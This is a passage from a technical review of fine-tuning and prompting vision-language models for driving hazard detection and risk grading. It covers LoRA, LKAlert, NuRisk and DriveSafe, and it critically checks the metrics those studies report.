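Adapter layers, an older way to train few weights, are small extra layers inserted between a model's existing ones. The model has to run them in sequence with the rest, which takes time. Hu and colleagues found that adapter layers increased the processing time of GPT-2 medium, a text model, by 21% to 30% for a single short input, but only 2% to 3% for a batch of 32 longer ones. The first figure is more relevant to a car, which assesses one scene at a time. LoRA avoids this delay because the product $BA$ can be added to $W_0$ after training, which leaves a matrix of the original size. Many papers call LoRA's matrices "adapters" too.

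For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. It also didn't reduce quality on GLUE, a set of language tests, where a smaller model called RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. These were text tasks, though, and driving also depends on vision.

### Which layers to train

Wang and Zhou freeze LKAlert's vision encoder and train only the language model. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) train 21.3 million of 7.1 billion parameters (0.30%). About 20 million of these are in the language model, 1.2 million in the vision encoder and 0.1 million in the network that connects them.

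A frozen vision encoder keeps its general abilities, but the rest of the model can use only what the encoder already extracts. An experiment in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* suggests that this can be a serious limit. The team trained a separate module to detect objects in 3D from the VLM's internal features. The module's mean average precision on nuScenes was 33.5% with the VLM frozen and 44.0% when the VLM was trained too. Evidently, distance and layout were hard to recover from the frozen features. The experiment measured object detection, not risk, but time-to-collision depends on distance, so a risk model with a frozen encoder may run into the same limit.

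### Deciding when to stop

The loss on the training examples can keep falling after the model has begun to memorise them. Researchers therefore set aside a validation set to compare checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and a test set for the final score. Ng and colleagues allowed up to ten passes through the training data but stopped early if the validation score failed to improve three times in a row. They tested the model on 500 other image-rule pairs in each domain.

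Using the same images to choose a checkpoint and report its score tends to make the score too high, because the checkpoint was chosen partly for how well it happened to suit those images. With video, two frames half a second apart can also look almost identical, so a model may do well on a test frame because it trained on the one next to it. Splitting the data by drive instead of by frame prevents this by keeping all frames from a drive together.

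### INSIGHT: pointing at the hazard

The next-token loss treats coordinates as text. If a hazard is at x = 544, the loss has no built-in notion that 545 is a much better answer than 944. Chen and colleagues therefore add a "head", a small network that predicts the hazard's position as numbers. It averages the model's internal vectors into one and turns that into a probability for each cell of a 16-by-16 grid over the image. The predicted position is the average of the cell positions, weighted by these probabilities:

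$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \sum_{c} p_c \, (x_c, y_c)$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of cell $c$, and $(x_c, y_c)$ is the position of that cell.

The total loss is $\lambda_{\text{text}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_{\text{coord}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{coord}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{coord}}$ is the squared distance between the predicted and correct points. A drawback of predicting the average position is that if the head puts half the probability on the left kerb and half on the right, the predicted hazard is in the middle of the road.

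Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B using LoRA at rank 8. Their data were 1,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. One annotator looked at each image for at most five seconds and marked one hazard, and two others reviewed 100 of the images. The team used 90% of the images for training and 10% for validation, with no separate test set.

The chosen version had a mean squared error of 2,323, or a typical error of about 48 pixels in images 1,280 pixels wide. The untrained model's error was 566,752, or about 753 pixels, but most of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. The untrained 2B and 7B models have the same error to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if both had given real positions. Most likely, neither gave coordinates that the script could read, and the script filled in a default. The top left corner, (0, 0), would produce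 about this error because it is 734 pixels from the centre of the image.

The 48-pixel error is better evidence. Chen and colleagues print four sample labels, and always guessing the average of those four positions would give a typical error of about 187 pixels. Four labels are a very small sample, but the comparison suggests that the model learned more than where hazards usually are.

The text scores barely measure how well a model identifies hazards. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, rose from 0.33 to 0.82 after training. But nine of the eleven words and numbers in the reference sentence never change, so a model that wrote the sentence with random coordinates would score about 9/11, or 0.818. The trained versions scored between 0.818 and 0.825. The text scores also can't measure reasoning, because the reference answers contain no reasons.

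About 100 validation images are enough to show that the trained model points fairly close to the annotator's mark, but too few to choose between similar versions. Chen and colleagues used these images to compare versions trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) and coordinate-loss weights. The 15 versions they list have mean squared errors from 2,303 to 2,611. If the pointing errors are roughly normally distributed, the 95% margin on a mean squared error of 2,323 over 100 images is about ±455, which covers all 15. Comparing versions on the same images removes some of this noise, but the best and worst still differ by only about 3 pixels in root-mean-square error.

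It is also unclear whether the coordinate loss helps. Cutting its weight from 0.1 to 0.0001 almost switches it off, but at the chosen learning rate the typical error rose only from 48.2 to 48.8 pixels.

### LKAlert: predicting lane-keeping failures

LKAlert's input is a dashcam frame, data from the car such as its speed, and two images that show where an older lane detector, LaneNet, finds lane markings. Wang and Zhou chose an older detector because many of the cars in their data are from 2019 to 2022, and a modern detector would find lanes that those cars might miss. They trained three sizes of Qwen model and tested each on 1,000 samples, of which 456 were failures.

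| Model | Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | untrained | 52.8% | 46.0% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | LoRA | 62.7% | 71.8% | 29.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | untrained | 55.5% | 66.7% | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LoRA | 68.9% | 76.6% | 45.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | untrained | 47.6% | 43.4% | 49.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LoRA | 69.8% | 78.0% | 46.7% | 58.6% |

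Always answering "No" would have an accuracy of 54.4%, so the untrained models had little or no skill. Training improved all three in different ways. The 3B model almost never gave warnings before training, but afterwards it caught nearly half of the failures. The 7B model caught slightly fewer failures than before (about 213 instead of 225) and improved only because it raised fewer false alarms (about 60 instead of 293). Its warnings are now far more likely to be correct, but it still misses more than half of the failures.

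The wording of the explanations improved much faster than the accuracy of the decisions. Most of the gain in text scores came within the first 3,000 training steps, while accuracy kept rising until between 6,000 and 9,000 steps. One would expect this from a loss in which the explanation has far more tokens than the decision.

Accuracy on the road could be lower for three reasons. Wang and Zhou removed frames from the failure clips if those frames showed no sign of what would cause the failure, so the test leaves out failures without a visible warning. The clips also run until 2.5 seconds after the failure, so some frames may show a problem that has already begun. The test samples weren't in the training set, but Wang and Zhou don't report separating the two sets by drive, so some test frames may be neighbours of training frames.

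Wang and Zhou's 7B model gave 1.97 answers per second after LoRA training, about eight times its earlier rate of 0.24. LoRA can't make a model compute faster, so the trained model was probably writing shorter answers. They conclude that LoRA didn't slow the model down, because its speed stayed roughly constant during training. The measurement is consistent with that but doesn't isolate LoRA's effect. Two answers per second is fast enough to be useful for a warning one to three seconds ahead, though the test ran on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card.

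### General Hazard Detection: checking scenes against rules

Ng and colleagues define a hazard as a broken safety rule. Their model receives an image and a set of rules, for example on pedestrian crossings, and outputs "complied", "violated" or "not applicable". The 3,006 images are mostly stock photographs of traffic, construction sites and warehouses, and the traffic rules come from Australian road law. The base model is LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 2023.

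They also tried to reduce the labelling work with active learning. The model answers each case with two different prompts, and people label only the cases where the answers disagree or the model's stated confidence is low. For the rest, the model's own answers serve as labels.

| Domain | Always "not applicable" | Basic prompt, no training | LoRA, about 4,000 human labels | LoRA with active learning |
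|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | about 59% | 60.4% | 89.6% | 89.2% (1,054 human labels) |
| Construction | about 67% | 39.8% | 90.6% | 89.8% (1,362) |
| Warehouse | about 56% | 39.0% | 83.2% | 89.6% (1,246) |

The first column shows the score for always answering "not applicable", based on that label's share of the whole dataset. The untrained model scored barely better than this in traffic and much worse in the other two domains. In traffic, training raised macro-F1, which weights all three labels equally, from 57.7% to 83.7%, so the gain isn't limited to the common label.

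But prompting can work better than the table suggests. With the basic prompt, the untrained model's accuracy averaged 46.4% over the three domains. Ng and colleagues raised this to 65.9% with a prompt that told the model to check whether the rule applies and to think before answering. LoRA with all the human labels averaged 87.8%, so the better prompt closed almost half of the gap without any training.

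Active learning needed about a quarter of the human labels in the traffic domain and lost almost no accuracy. In the warehouse domain, it beat training on human labels alone by 6.4 points. Replacing human labels with the model's predictions shouldn't normally help, which suggests that results may vary by several points between training runs.

These scores measure whether a model can apply rules to fairly clear photographs. A driver holding a phone on an empty road breaks a rule but may be in little danger, and a driver who obeys every rule can still be about to crash.

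### What training can damage

A model can lose general abilities when it trains on a narrow task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Removing LoRA's correction restores the original model, but the correction affects every answer while it is active.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports that Alpamayo-1.5, a 10-billion-parameter driving model built on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, scored 7.5% on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. The 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2 scored 82.8%. The gap may overstate how much knowledge the model lost, because the Qwen team warns that some of its low scores may come from failures to follow instructions and from differences in input format. Given a multiple-choice question about the car's lane, for example, it output an object code in the style of a driving dataset instead of one of the options. Whatever the cause, a script that needs a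 risk grade from 0 to 5 would fail on such an answer.

To limit forgetting, the Qwen team included general image-and-text examples, which made up 31% of the final training mixture. The fine-tuned model's average on ten general tests was 66.4, compared with 67.4 for its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, but its score for counting objects fell from 35.9 to 31.7. Its average on driving questions rose from 63.5 to 69.4.

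Much of that gain came on tests whose own training data were in the mixture. The score rose from 53.0 to 66.1 on SURDS, which tests spatial understanding, and from 62.5 to 70.7 on the safety questions of WaymoQA. It rose by only 1.1 points on VLADBench and fell by 1.8 on the multiple-choice part of Ego3D-Bench, neither of which was among the listed training sources. But some of what the model learned carried over. Its error in estimating distances on Ego3D-Bench fell by 41%, and its score on an in-house test of driving decisions in Chinese cities rose from 59 to 71, although the training mixture had no comparable data.

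Driving models like this one can serve as a starting point for risk training. TechNode (2026) reports that the code and weights of Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B are available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Other driving or robotics models from 2026 include UniDriveVLA and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-nano. But a specialised model isn't necessarily better. In the Qwen team's comparison, the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B averaged a higher score on driving questions than all eight specialised models from other developers, most of which were larger.

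## Which method does better on the same scenes? The NuRisk experiments

The fine-tuning studies in the last section mostly compared a tuned model with the same model before tuning. In *NuRisk*, Gao and colleagues also compared their tuned model with larger commercial models on the same dataset, using several prompts. From images, their tuned model graded 41% of cases correctly and the best prompted model 33%, so they conclude that fine-tuning works better. But a prompted model reached 92% when they also gave it the positions and speeds as text.

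### The scenes and the grades

NuRisk contains about 2,900 scenarios: 1,000 from Waymo's open driving data, 850 from nuScenes and 1,000 from CommonRoad, a traffic simulator. The real recordings contain few dangerous moments, so the team chose simulated scenarios that end in a collision or come very close to one. Each sample covers one road user in one short sequence. Of the roughly 1.1 million samples, only 64,000 come from the simulator.

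For every half second of driving, software draws the road from above, out to 30 m around the ego vehicle, and shows each road user as a coloured shape. Each sample has five consecutive pictures. In the published version, *Nurisk ICRA2026*, the question identifies the ego vehicle and gives its size. The model must then give the risk, in JSON, from one numbered road user in the last picture.

A program computes the correct grade from the distance and the TTC, both lengthwise and sideways. The code that Gao and colleagues published lists these thresholds:

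| Grade | Label | Distance | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collision | below 0.3 m | below 0.15 s |
| 1 | Extreme | below 0.8 m | below 0.65 s |
| 2 | High | below 1.3 m | below 1.15 s |
| 3 | Medium | below 3 m | below 3 s |
| 4 | Low | below 5 m | below 5 s |
| 5 | Negligible | 5 m or more | 5 s or more |

The two columns can give different grades. A car 20 m ahead with a TTC of 2 seconds is a 5 by distance and a 3 by time. The program combines the two into one grade, with weights that depend on the road user's direction. The scale is fairly lenient. A TTC of 1.2 seconds is only "medium", although some traffic studies count anything under 1.5 seconds as a conflict. Gao and colleagues compared a sample of the grades with human annotations but don't report how well the two agreed.

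The dangerous grades are hard to tell apart in a picture. If each picture were 600 pixels wide, one pixel would cover 10 cm, and the distance thresholds for grades 0, 1 and 2 would be five pixels apart. To estimate TTC, the model would also have to measure how far a shape moved between pictures.

### What overhead views leave untested

By drawing everything from above, the team got one format for all three sources. Automated vehicles often build a similar view from their own sensors, so in principle a model trained on these pictures could use that view. Distances are also easier to read from above because a metre has the same length everywhere in the picture, whereas in a camera image it shrinks with distance.

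But the team drew the pictures from recorded positions, so the model never has to find a cyclist in the dark or judge distance through a wet windscreen. The pictures also leave out brake lights and which way pedestrians are looking. A NuRisk score therefore doesn't measure how well a model would grade risk from dashcam footage.

A more basic problem with using such a model in a car is that any software that can draw this picture already has every road user's position and can get their speeds by comparing two moments. It could compute the grade directly, as the team's program does. The image-only test is still useful for finding out whether a VLM can read motion from a series of diagrams.

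### Prompting with images only

The first experiment tested seven models from 2025 or earlier, with four prompts of increasing length. The basic prompt asked only for the grade. The second added instructions, the safety measures with their thresholds, and typical collision patterns. The third also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth added solved examples. The table shows the models' accuracy.

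| Model | Basic | With context | Plus reasoning steps | Plus solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 33% | 30% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 15% | 33% | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 22% | 16% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 13% | 17% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14% | 12% | 18% | 22% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14% | 20% | 21% | 19% |

The context more than doubled the accuracy of both Gemini models. This isn't surprising, since a model can't apply thresholds it hasn't been given. More surprisingly, three of the other five models did worse with the context. GPT-5-Mini had by far the best basic score, but all its later scores were lower.

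Reasoning steps and solved examples didn't help Gemini, and they more than doubled its response time, from about 45 seconds to between 95 and 107. For the three Qwen models, the solved examples raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points. It is hard to tell whether these gains are real because Gao and colleagues don't state how many samples they tested. At an accuracy of 20%, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points either way with 100 samples and about 2.5 with 1,000.

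The paper gives these response times in milliseconds, but they must be in seconds. Its text reports 10.2 seconds for the tuned model and describes this as four times faster than the leading commercial model, which the table lists at about 45.

### Adding positions and speeds as text

In the second experiment, the prompt also listed the position, velocity and acceleration of the ego vehicle and of nearby vehicles. With this text and the context prompt, Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 92% accuracy, and its mean absolute error (MAE) fell from 1.23 to 0.20. It also answered in about 27 seconds instead of 46.

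The text contains the quantities the team used to compute the labels, and the context prompt supplies the thresholds. Gemini had to subtract positions and speeds, divide one difference by the other and compare the result with the thresholds. So the 92% measures how reliably it follows a written procedure. The team's program follows the same procedure without errors, because its output defines the correct labels.

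Gemini's mistakes were also large. With an MAE of 0.20 and 8% of answers wrong, its wrong answers were off by 2.5 grades on average. An error of that size is enough to turn a "high" risk into something between "low" and "negligible", although the averages don't show whether Gemini rated risks too high or too low.

The images seem to have added very little. Gemini's accuracy was 91% with one picture instead of five. The team didn't test Gemini-2.5-Flash on the text alone, which would have shown how much the images helped. They attribute their only text-only figure, 83% for the older Gemini-1.5-Pro, to an earlier study, *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models* (Gao, Piccinini and Betz, 2025).

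The same information helped the open models much less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached at most 25% with the text, compared with 22% without it. InternVL3-8B reached 20% with one picture, the text and the context prompt, and adding a request for reasoning steps to the prompt raised this to 39%. The paper concludes that such steps don't help much, which is true of Gemini, but they nearly doubled InternVL3's accuracy.

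Gao and colleagues blame the open models' limited context windows (the amount of input they can process at once), citing the rise in InternVL3's response time from 1.36 to over 21 seconds. But adding the text and the context prompt raised it only to 1.54 seconds. The rest of the increase came with the request for reasoning steps, so the model was most likely writing longer answers. The limited windows could still be a problem, but the response times aren't evidence of that.

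### Fine-tuning a small model

For the third experiment, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50,000 samples, less than 5% of the dataset, for two passes. They used LoRA on the language model and on part of the network that connects it to the vision encoder, and froze the encoder. They trained one version at rank 64 and one at rank 256. The rank-256 version was more accurate, at 41.1%.

| Model and method | Input | Accuracy | MAE | QWK | Response time |
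|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, context prompt | images | 33% | 1.25 | 0.88 | 45.2 s |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, context prompt | images and text | 92% | 0.20 | 0.84 | 26.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, basic prompt | images | 14% | 1.87 | 0.51 | 12.0 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, longest prompt | images | 22% | 1.53 | 0.68 | 19.6 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, context and reasoning steps | images and text | 25% | 1.55 | 0.20 | 23.0 s |
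| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LoRA at rank 256 | images | 41% | 1.01 | 0.28 | 10.2 s |

The most controlled comparison is between the versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since they share a backbone. With images as input, the trained version was 27 points more accurate than the untrained version with the basic prompt and 19 points more accurate than it was with the best prompt. This is strong evidence that training helped this model more than prompting did. The trained version beat Gemini by only 8 points, and Gemini had been given the thresholds but not trained on the task.

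The paper reports no test of a tuned model that also receives the positions and speeds. Such a test would show whether a small model can learn to do the calculation that Gemini did from a prompt. Without it, the experiments can't show whether prompting or fine-tuning is better in general. The 92% and the 41% come from different models with different inputs, and most of the gap is probably due to the input.

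Whether 41% is a good accuracy depends on how common each grade was in the test. The paper describes the grades as balanced, which would make random guessing right 17% of the time. If the table is correct, however, the grades in the second experiment were less even than that. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy, MAE and QWK with text are consistent with each other only if the average squared difference expected by chance was below about 5.5, whereas two evenly spread sets of grades would give 5.8. Grade 5 may well be the most common, because the pictures reach 30 m and anything more than 5 m and 5 seconds away is "negligible". If 40% of the test cases had that grade, a model that always answered "5" would almost match the tuned model's accuracy. The tuned model's QWK of 0.28 shows some skill beyond this, since a constant answer would get 0.

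Little of the gain in speed came from training. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 12.0 seconds with the basic prompt, and the tuned version took 10.2. The 75% reduction in time the paper reports is relative to Gemini, a much larger model that the team used over the internet. The tuned model is also far too slow for warnings, because a car travelling at 15 m/s covers about 150 m in ten seconds.

### Scores that can't all be right

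Fine-tuning seems to have done much worse than prompting on QWK, which gives credit for putting cases in nearly the right order. The fine-tuned model scored 0.28, far below prompted Gemini-2.5-Pro at 0.88 and even below the same model before fine-tuning, at 0.51. We should check whether the printed scores are possible before drawing a conclusion from them.

With whole-number grades, MAE can't be lower than 1 minus the accuracy. InternVL3-8B has an accuracy of 19% with the longest prompt, so its MAE must be at least 0.81, but the paper lists 0.33. All four image-only results for InternVL3-8B and all four for Qwen-VL-Plus have MAEs that are too low for their accuracy.

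Gemini's QWK fails a similar check. For a whole-number error $e$ of 1 or more, $e^2$ is at least $3e - 2$. The mean squared error is therefore at least

$$3 \times \text{MAE} - 2 \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

For Gemini-2.5-Pro with the context prompt, this is 3 × 1.25 − 2 × 0.67 = 2.41. On a scale from 0 to 5, the squared difference expected by chance can exceed the observed one by at most 12.5, so QWK can be at most 12.5/(12.5 + 2.41), or about 0.84. The listed 0.88 is therefore impossible. The listed QWKs are impossible for all six Gemini results with images and a longer prompt, including the 0.89 that the first section gave as an example of a high QWK with low accuracy.

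There are several possible explanations:

- The team may have counted unreadable answers as wrong for accuracy but left them out of MAE. In InternVL3's case, at least 67% of the readable answers would then be correct, so at most 28% of all its answers could have been readable. This wouldn't explain Gemini's QWK if the team computed QWK and MAE from the same answers.
- They may have computed the measures on different sets of scenes. This could explain both problems.
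- There may be an error in the scoring code or in the table.

The paper doesn't contain enough information to tell which of these is right, so the QWK comparison can't yet show which model orders the cases better. Gemini may still do better than the tuned model, since Gemini's true QWK could easily be above 0.28 even if it is well below 0.84.

With the context prompt, Qwen-VL-Max has a lower MAE (0.96) than the tuned model (1.01), and its scores pass both checks. This also qualifies the claim that the tuned models beat all commercial models on nearly every measure. Qwen-VL-Max's accuracy is only 16%, so it was often wrong, but usually by a single grade. Which of the two tuned versions does better also depends on the measure. The rank 64 version had a slightly higher QWK (0.304), and the team calls it the best in its code repository.

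### Did the tuned model learn what causes risk?

Gao and colleagues also scored the distances and times to collision (TTCs) in the models' answers, counting a distance as correct within 0.5 m and a TTC within 0.5 seconds. The tuned model was correct on 34.1% of lengthwise distances, 26.0% of sideways distances, 27.0% of lengthwise TTCs and 26.4% of sideways TTCs. The commercial models scored zero on all four. Gao and colleagues conclude that the tuned model has learned the causal relationship between vehicle motion and risk.

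The zeros are suspicious because a model that gets a third of the grades right should occasionally get a distance right to within half a metre by luck. The reference answers follow conventions that are hard to guess, such as a sideways distance of 0 when the road user is directly ahead or behind. The tuned model was trained on 50,000 examples that use these conventions. The commercial models may have used other conventions or a format that the scoring script couldn't read.

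Some of the tuned model's correct distances may also be easy guesses. In 15 of 62 published samples (24%) from the simulated part of the dataset, the first sideways distance listed is within 0.5 m of zero. A model that always answered "0" would therefore be right about as often on these samples as the tuned model was on sideways distances in the test (26.0%). The sample is small and may differ from the test data. For lengthwise distances, always answering "0" would be right in only 16% of the samples, so the tuned model's 34.1% is better evidence that it reads positions from the pictures.

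If all the scores come from the same cases, the tuned model also gave many correct grades without a correct TTC, so a correct grade doesn't prove that the model calculated it correctly. It graded 41.1% of cases correctly but got the sideways TTC right in only 26.4%. At least 14.7% of all cases therefore had a correct grade and a wrong sideways TTC, which is more than a third of its correct grades. Many of these errors may be harmless, because a road user 20 m away is graded 5 by distance even if the model puts it at 17 m.

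A test of causal reasoning would change one thing at a time. It could, for example, redraw a sequence with the other car approaching twice as fast and check whether the model's TTC and grade change as the formula predicts. Gao and colleagues don't report such a test. Their results are consistent with a model that estimates positions roughly and has learned which arrangements of shapes usually go with which grades.

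### Later tests by the same group and others

No scores for newer models on NuRisk seem to be available, but the group has since tested some on related tasks. *EgoDyn-Bench* (Schäfer, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about the ego vehicle's motion in 1,000 three-second clips, half of them real camera recordings. From the images alone, Gemini 3 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 47.0% and GPT-5.1 had 45.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38.9%, and shuffling the frames barely changed its score (39.0%), so it apparently did not use their order.

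Text helped there too. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose to 59.6% when it was given a short summary of the car's speed and acceleration and no images, and adding the images lowered it to 54.7%. The questions were about motion, not risk, but the results suggest that the weakness seen in NuRisk isn't limited to overhead diagrams or to models from 2025.

*StyleVLA* (Gao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a study of route planning, comes closest to the missing test. The models received an overhead picture and the states of the ten nearest road users as text, and planned the next three seconds of driving. A plan succeeded if it stayed within 1 m, on average, of the path chosen by a conventional planning program. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded in 39.5% of cases and took 1.9 seconds per answer, compared with 16.4% and 74 seconds for a prompted Gemini-3-Pro.

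In that study, a small tuned model beat a large prompted one even though both had the numbers. But that task favours training more than NuRisk does, because many different paths can be safe and only the tuned model was trained on examples of the ones the planning program selects. A NuRisk grade, by contrast, follows from thresholds that fit in a prompt. The study also suggests that 50,000 training samples may not have been enough for NuRisk. In the study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate was still rising at that size, from 20.6% with 4,500 samples to 29.4% with 40,000 and 33.2% with 50,000.

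Fine-tuning also did well on a simpler question about camera images. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a road scene contained something out of place, such as traffic lights being carried on a truck. Their tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right in 93.8% of cases, more than any of the prompted models they tested. In *Safety4DM*, a tuned 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beat the untuned 8-billion version on road hazards. But grading severity is harder than answering a yes-or-no question, even after training. *Safety4DM*'s tuned models recognised floodwater over 99% of the time but got both the hazard and its severity right in fewer than 79% of the floodwater cases.

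Other researchers can't yet repeat the NuRisk experiments in full. The group's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, TUM-AVS, has 63,700 samples, and Gao and colleagues will upload the Waymo and nuScenes parts later, according to the dataset's description. Their project page still lists the tuned model's weights as unreleased. The published samples would still be enough to train a model with the missing text input, because the reference answers include each road user's distance in every picture where it appears, and the change in distance between pictures gives its relative speed.

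## How much does a written scene description help, with and without training?

In the NuRisk experiments, a prompted Gemini model graded 92% of cases correctly when it was given positions and speeds as text. The positions and speeds were exact because they came from the dataset's own records. On the road, other software has to produce the description from cameras and other sensors, and it makes mistakes.

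### What a description keeps and what it loses

In description-first systems, specialised tools find the lanes and road users and estimate motion and distance. The system converts the results to text, which a language model uses to judge the risk.

The text description in *Visionary Co-Driver* (2025), for example, records the surface each person in view is on, their distance and their speed, with the frames for which each entry holds. In the worked example in its prompt, a fast-moving person is on the pavement until frame 20 and on the road from frame 21, and their distance changes from "near" to "very close". A language model can recognise the danger from this text without the image.

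Such a system doesn't need a VLM to estimate distance and motion from image features, and its errors are easier to trace. If the record puts a cyclist at 30 m who was actually at 10 m, the error came from the depth tool. If the record correctly says 10 m and the language model still answers "low risk", the error came from the language model.

But the language model can't recover what the tools missed. If the detector misses one pedestrian in twenty, neither prompting nor training the language model will restore them. Fixed fields also leave out anything their designers didn't think of, such as a driver waving a pedestrian across. Coarse categories lose information too, because nobody can calculate a time-to-collision from "near" and "high speed".

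Data from different sensors can also conflict. If the camera software reports a truck at 22 m and the lidar software reports a van at 20 m, the language model may treat them as two vehicles. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before the prompt to prevent this. The software converts all positions to one coordinate system, matches entries that describe the same object and averages their measurements, giving more weight to reliable sources. It chooses the object's type by weighted vote and flags whatever remains unclear. In tests on nuScenes and Waymo data, duplicates fell below 1% and the sources' attributes agreed about 98% of the time. These figures measure consistency, so they would not reveal a cyclist that every sensor missed.

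### With exact data, the wording still matters

Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *From Words to Collisions*, removed perception errors by using simulated traffic. They ran a route-planning program in 6,000 scenarios in CommonRoad, the simulator that also supplied part of NuRisk. About 1,000 runs ended in a collision. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro text descriptions of 100 runs with a collision and 100 without, and asked it whether the ego vehicle had hit anything.

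Gemini recognised only 12 of the 100 collisions when the text gave every vehicle's position in map coordinates, so its accuracy was at most 56%. It recognised 96 collisions when the text instead described each road user relative to the ego vehicle, and it correctly identified 80 of the safe runs as safe, for an accuracy of 88%.

With map coordinates, the model has to work out where each road user is relative to the ego vehicle at every moment. In the second version, software does this and adds phrases stating, for example, that a road user is approaching from the front. These phrases are part of the answer, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the coordinates.

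An earlier version of the paper, from February 2025, reports similar results. Three models had to name the road user that the ego vehicle had hit, and they did best when the text already contained the time-to-collision and distance values. GPT-4o was the most accurate with every kind of text. Both tests covered runs in which the collision, if any, had already happened, so they don't measure whether a model can predict one.

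### One pipeline, prompted and tuned

*DriveSafe* builds its descriptions from real dashcam clips in the DRAMA dataset, and its developers tested the same pipeline with and without training. It works in four steps:

1. One tool marks the road and lanes, another measures how parts of the image move between frames, and a third estimates each object's distance. Qwen2.5-VL adds a general description of the clip.
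2. Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only language model, combines all this into a paragraph that includes the objects' boxes as coordinates.
3. From this paragraph, the language model decides whether each object is a risk and gives a reason, some keywords and a box.
4. A fixed table turns the keywords into a safety suggestion. "Traffic light red" means stop, for example, and "cut-in" means slow down.

The team made the tuned version by training a small set of added weights in the language model, leaving the perception tools unchanged. The table compares the tuned and untuned versions with three VLMs that answered from the video. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each suggestion, giving common suggestions more weight. CLAIR uses another language model to score, from 0 to 100, how closely a caption's meaning matches the reference.

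| System | Correct suggestions | Weighted F1 | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 | CLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 3 | 13.0% | 19.6% | 4.3% | 24.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15.8% | 21.0% | 13.1% | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18.9% | 23.2% | 0.0% | 24.3 |
| Pipeline, prompted | 23.5% | 24.8% | 0.9% | 30.5 |
| Pipeline, tuned | 52.9% | 37.2% | 74.8% | 58.9 |

Without training, the description helped a little, raising accuracy by 4.6 points and weighted F1 by 1.6 over Qwen2.5-VL. All the prompted systems were weak, given that random guessing among the seven suggestions would be right about 14% of the time. Training helped far more on every measure, but the size of the gain is misleading.

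**Suggestions.** The tuned model's accuracy more than doubled while its weighted F1 rose by half. The team suspects that it leans towards the most common classes, and some arithmetic supports this. If a suggestion is correct in a share $p$ of the scenes, a model that always gives it has

$$\text{accuracy} = p, \qquad \text{weighted } F_1 = \frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

A model that always gives the same answer and is right 52.85% of the time has a weighted F1 of 36.5%. The tuned model's scores were close to this, with the same accuracy and a weighted F1 of 37.15%. It did vary its answers, since the paper shows scenes in which it correctly chose "slow down" and "yield". But "stop" makes up about 60% of the keywords the paper counts in the dataset. If "stop" is also correct in 60% of the test scenes, always answering "stop" would beat the tuned model on both measures.

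Poor training labels may have contributed. People labelled the test set, but a language model labelled the training set from DRAMA's captions. Llama 3.1, the best of the four labelling models compared, matched the human labels on only 47.6% of the test cases. A model trained on labels this noisy has little chance to learn when to yield and when to slow down.

Part of the jump in correct boxes from 0.9% to 74.8% may come from formatting rather than a new ability to find hazards. The prompted model had boxes in its input and mainly had to copy the right one, yet even at a very lenient threshold (an IoU of 0.1), only 3.4% of its boxes counted as correct. A coordinate system that didn't match the reference would explain this better than consistently bad choices. The 0.0% for Qwen2.5-VL may also reflect a formatting problem, since Godbole and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version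 could correctly box 38% of the pedestrians and cyclists in frames from the same dataset.

The 74.8% is still a good result, but it is about the same as the 74.4% of an earlier system that learned directly from the video. That system also had a higher average IoU (66.8% against 59.8%). The team didn't fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL on the clips, which would have been the natural comparison. So the experiment shows that training helped this pipeline a great deal, but not that a trained model does better with a written description than with the images.

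**Captions.** Fine-tuning raised BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words a caption shares with the reference, from 10.6 to 60.4. DRAMA's captions reuse phrases such as "in the ego lane", and a model can raise its score by learning them. The tuned model seems to have done so. Its score for single words (64.5) is barely higher than its BLEU-4, so most of the words it got right were part of longer matching runs. HoP, an earlier trained system, scored higher on single words (76.2) but lower on BLEU-4 (56.3).

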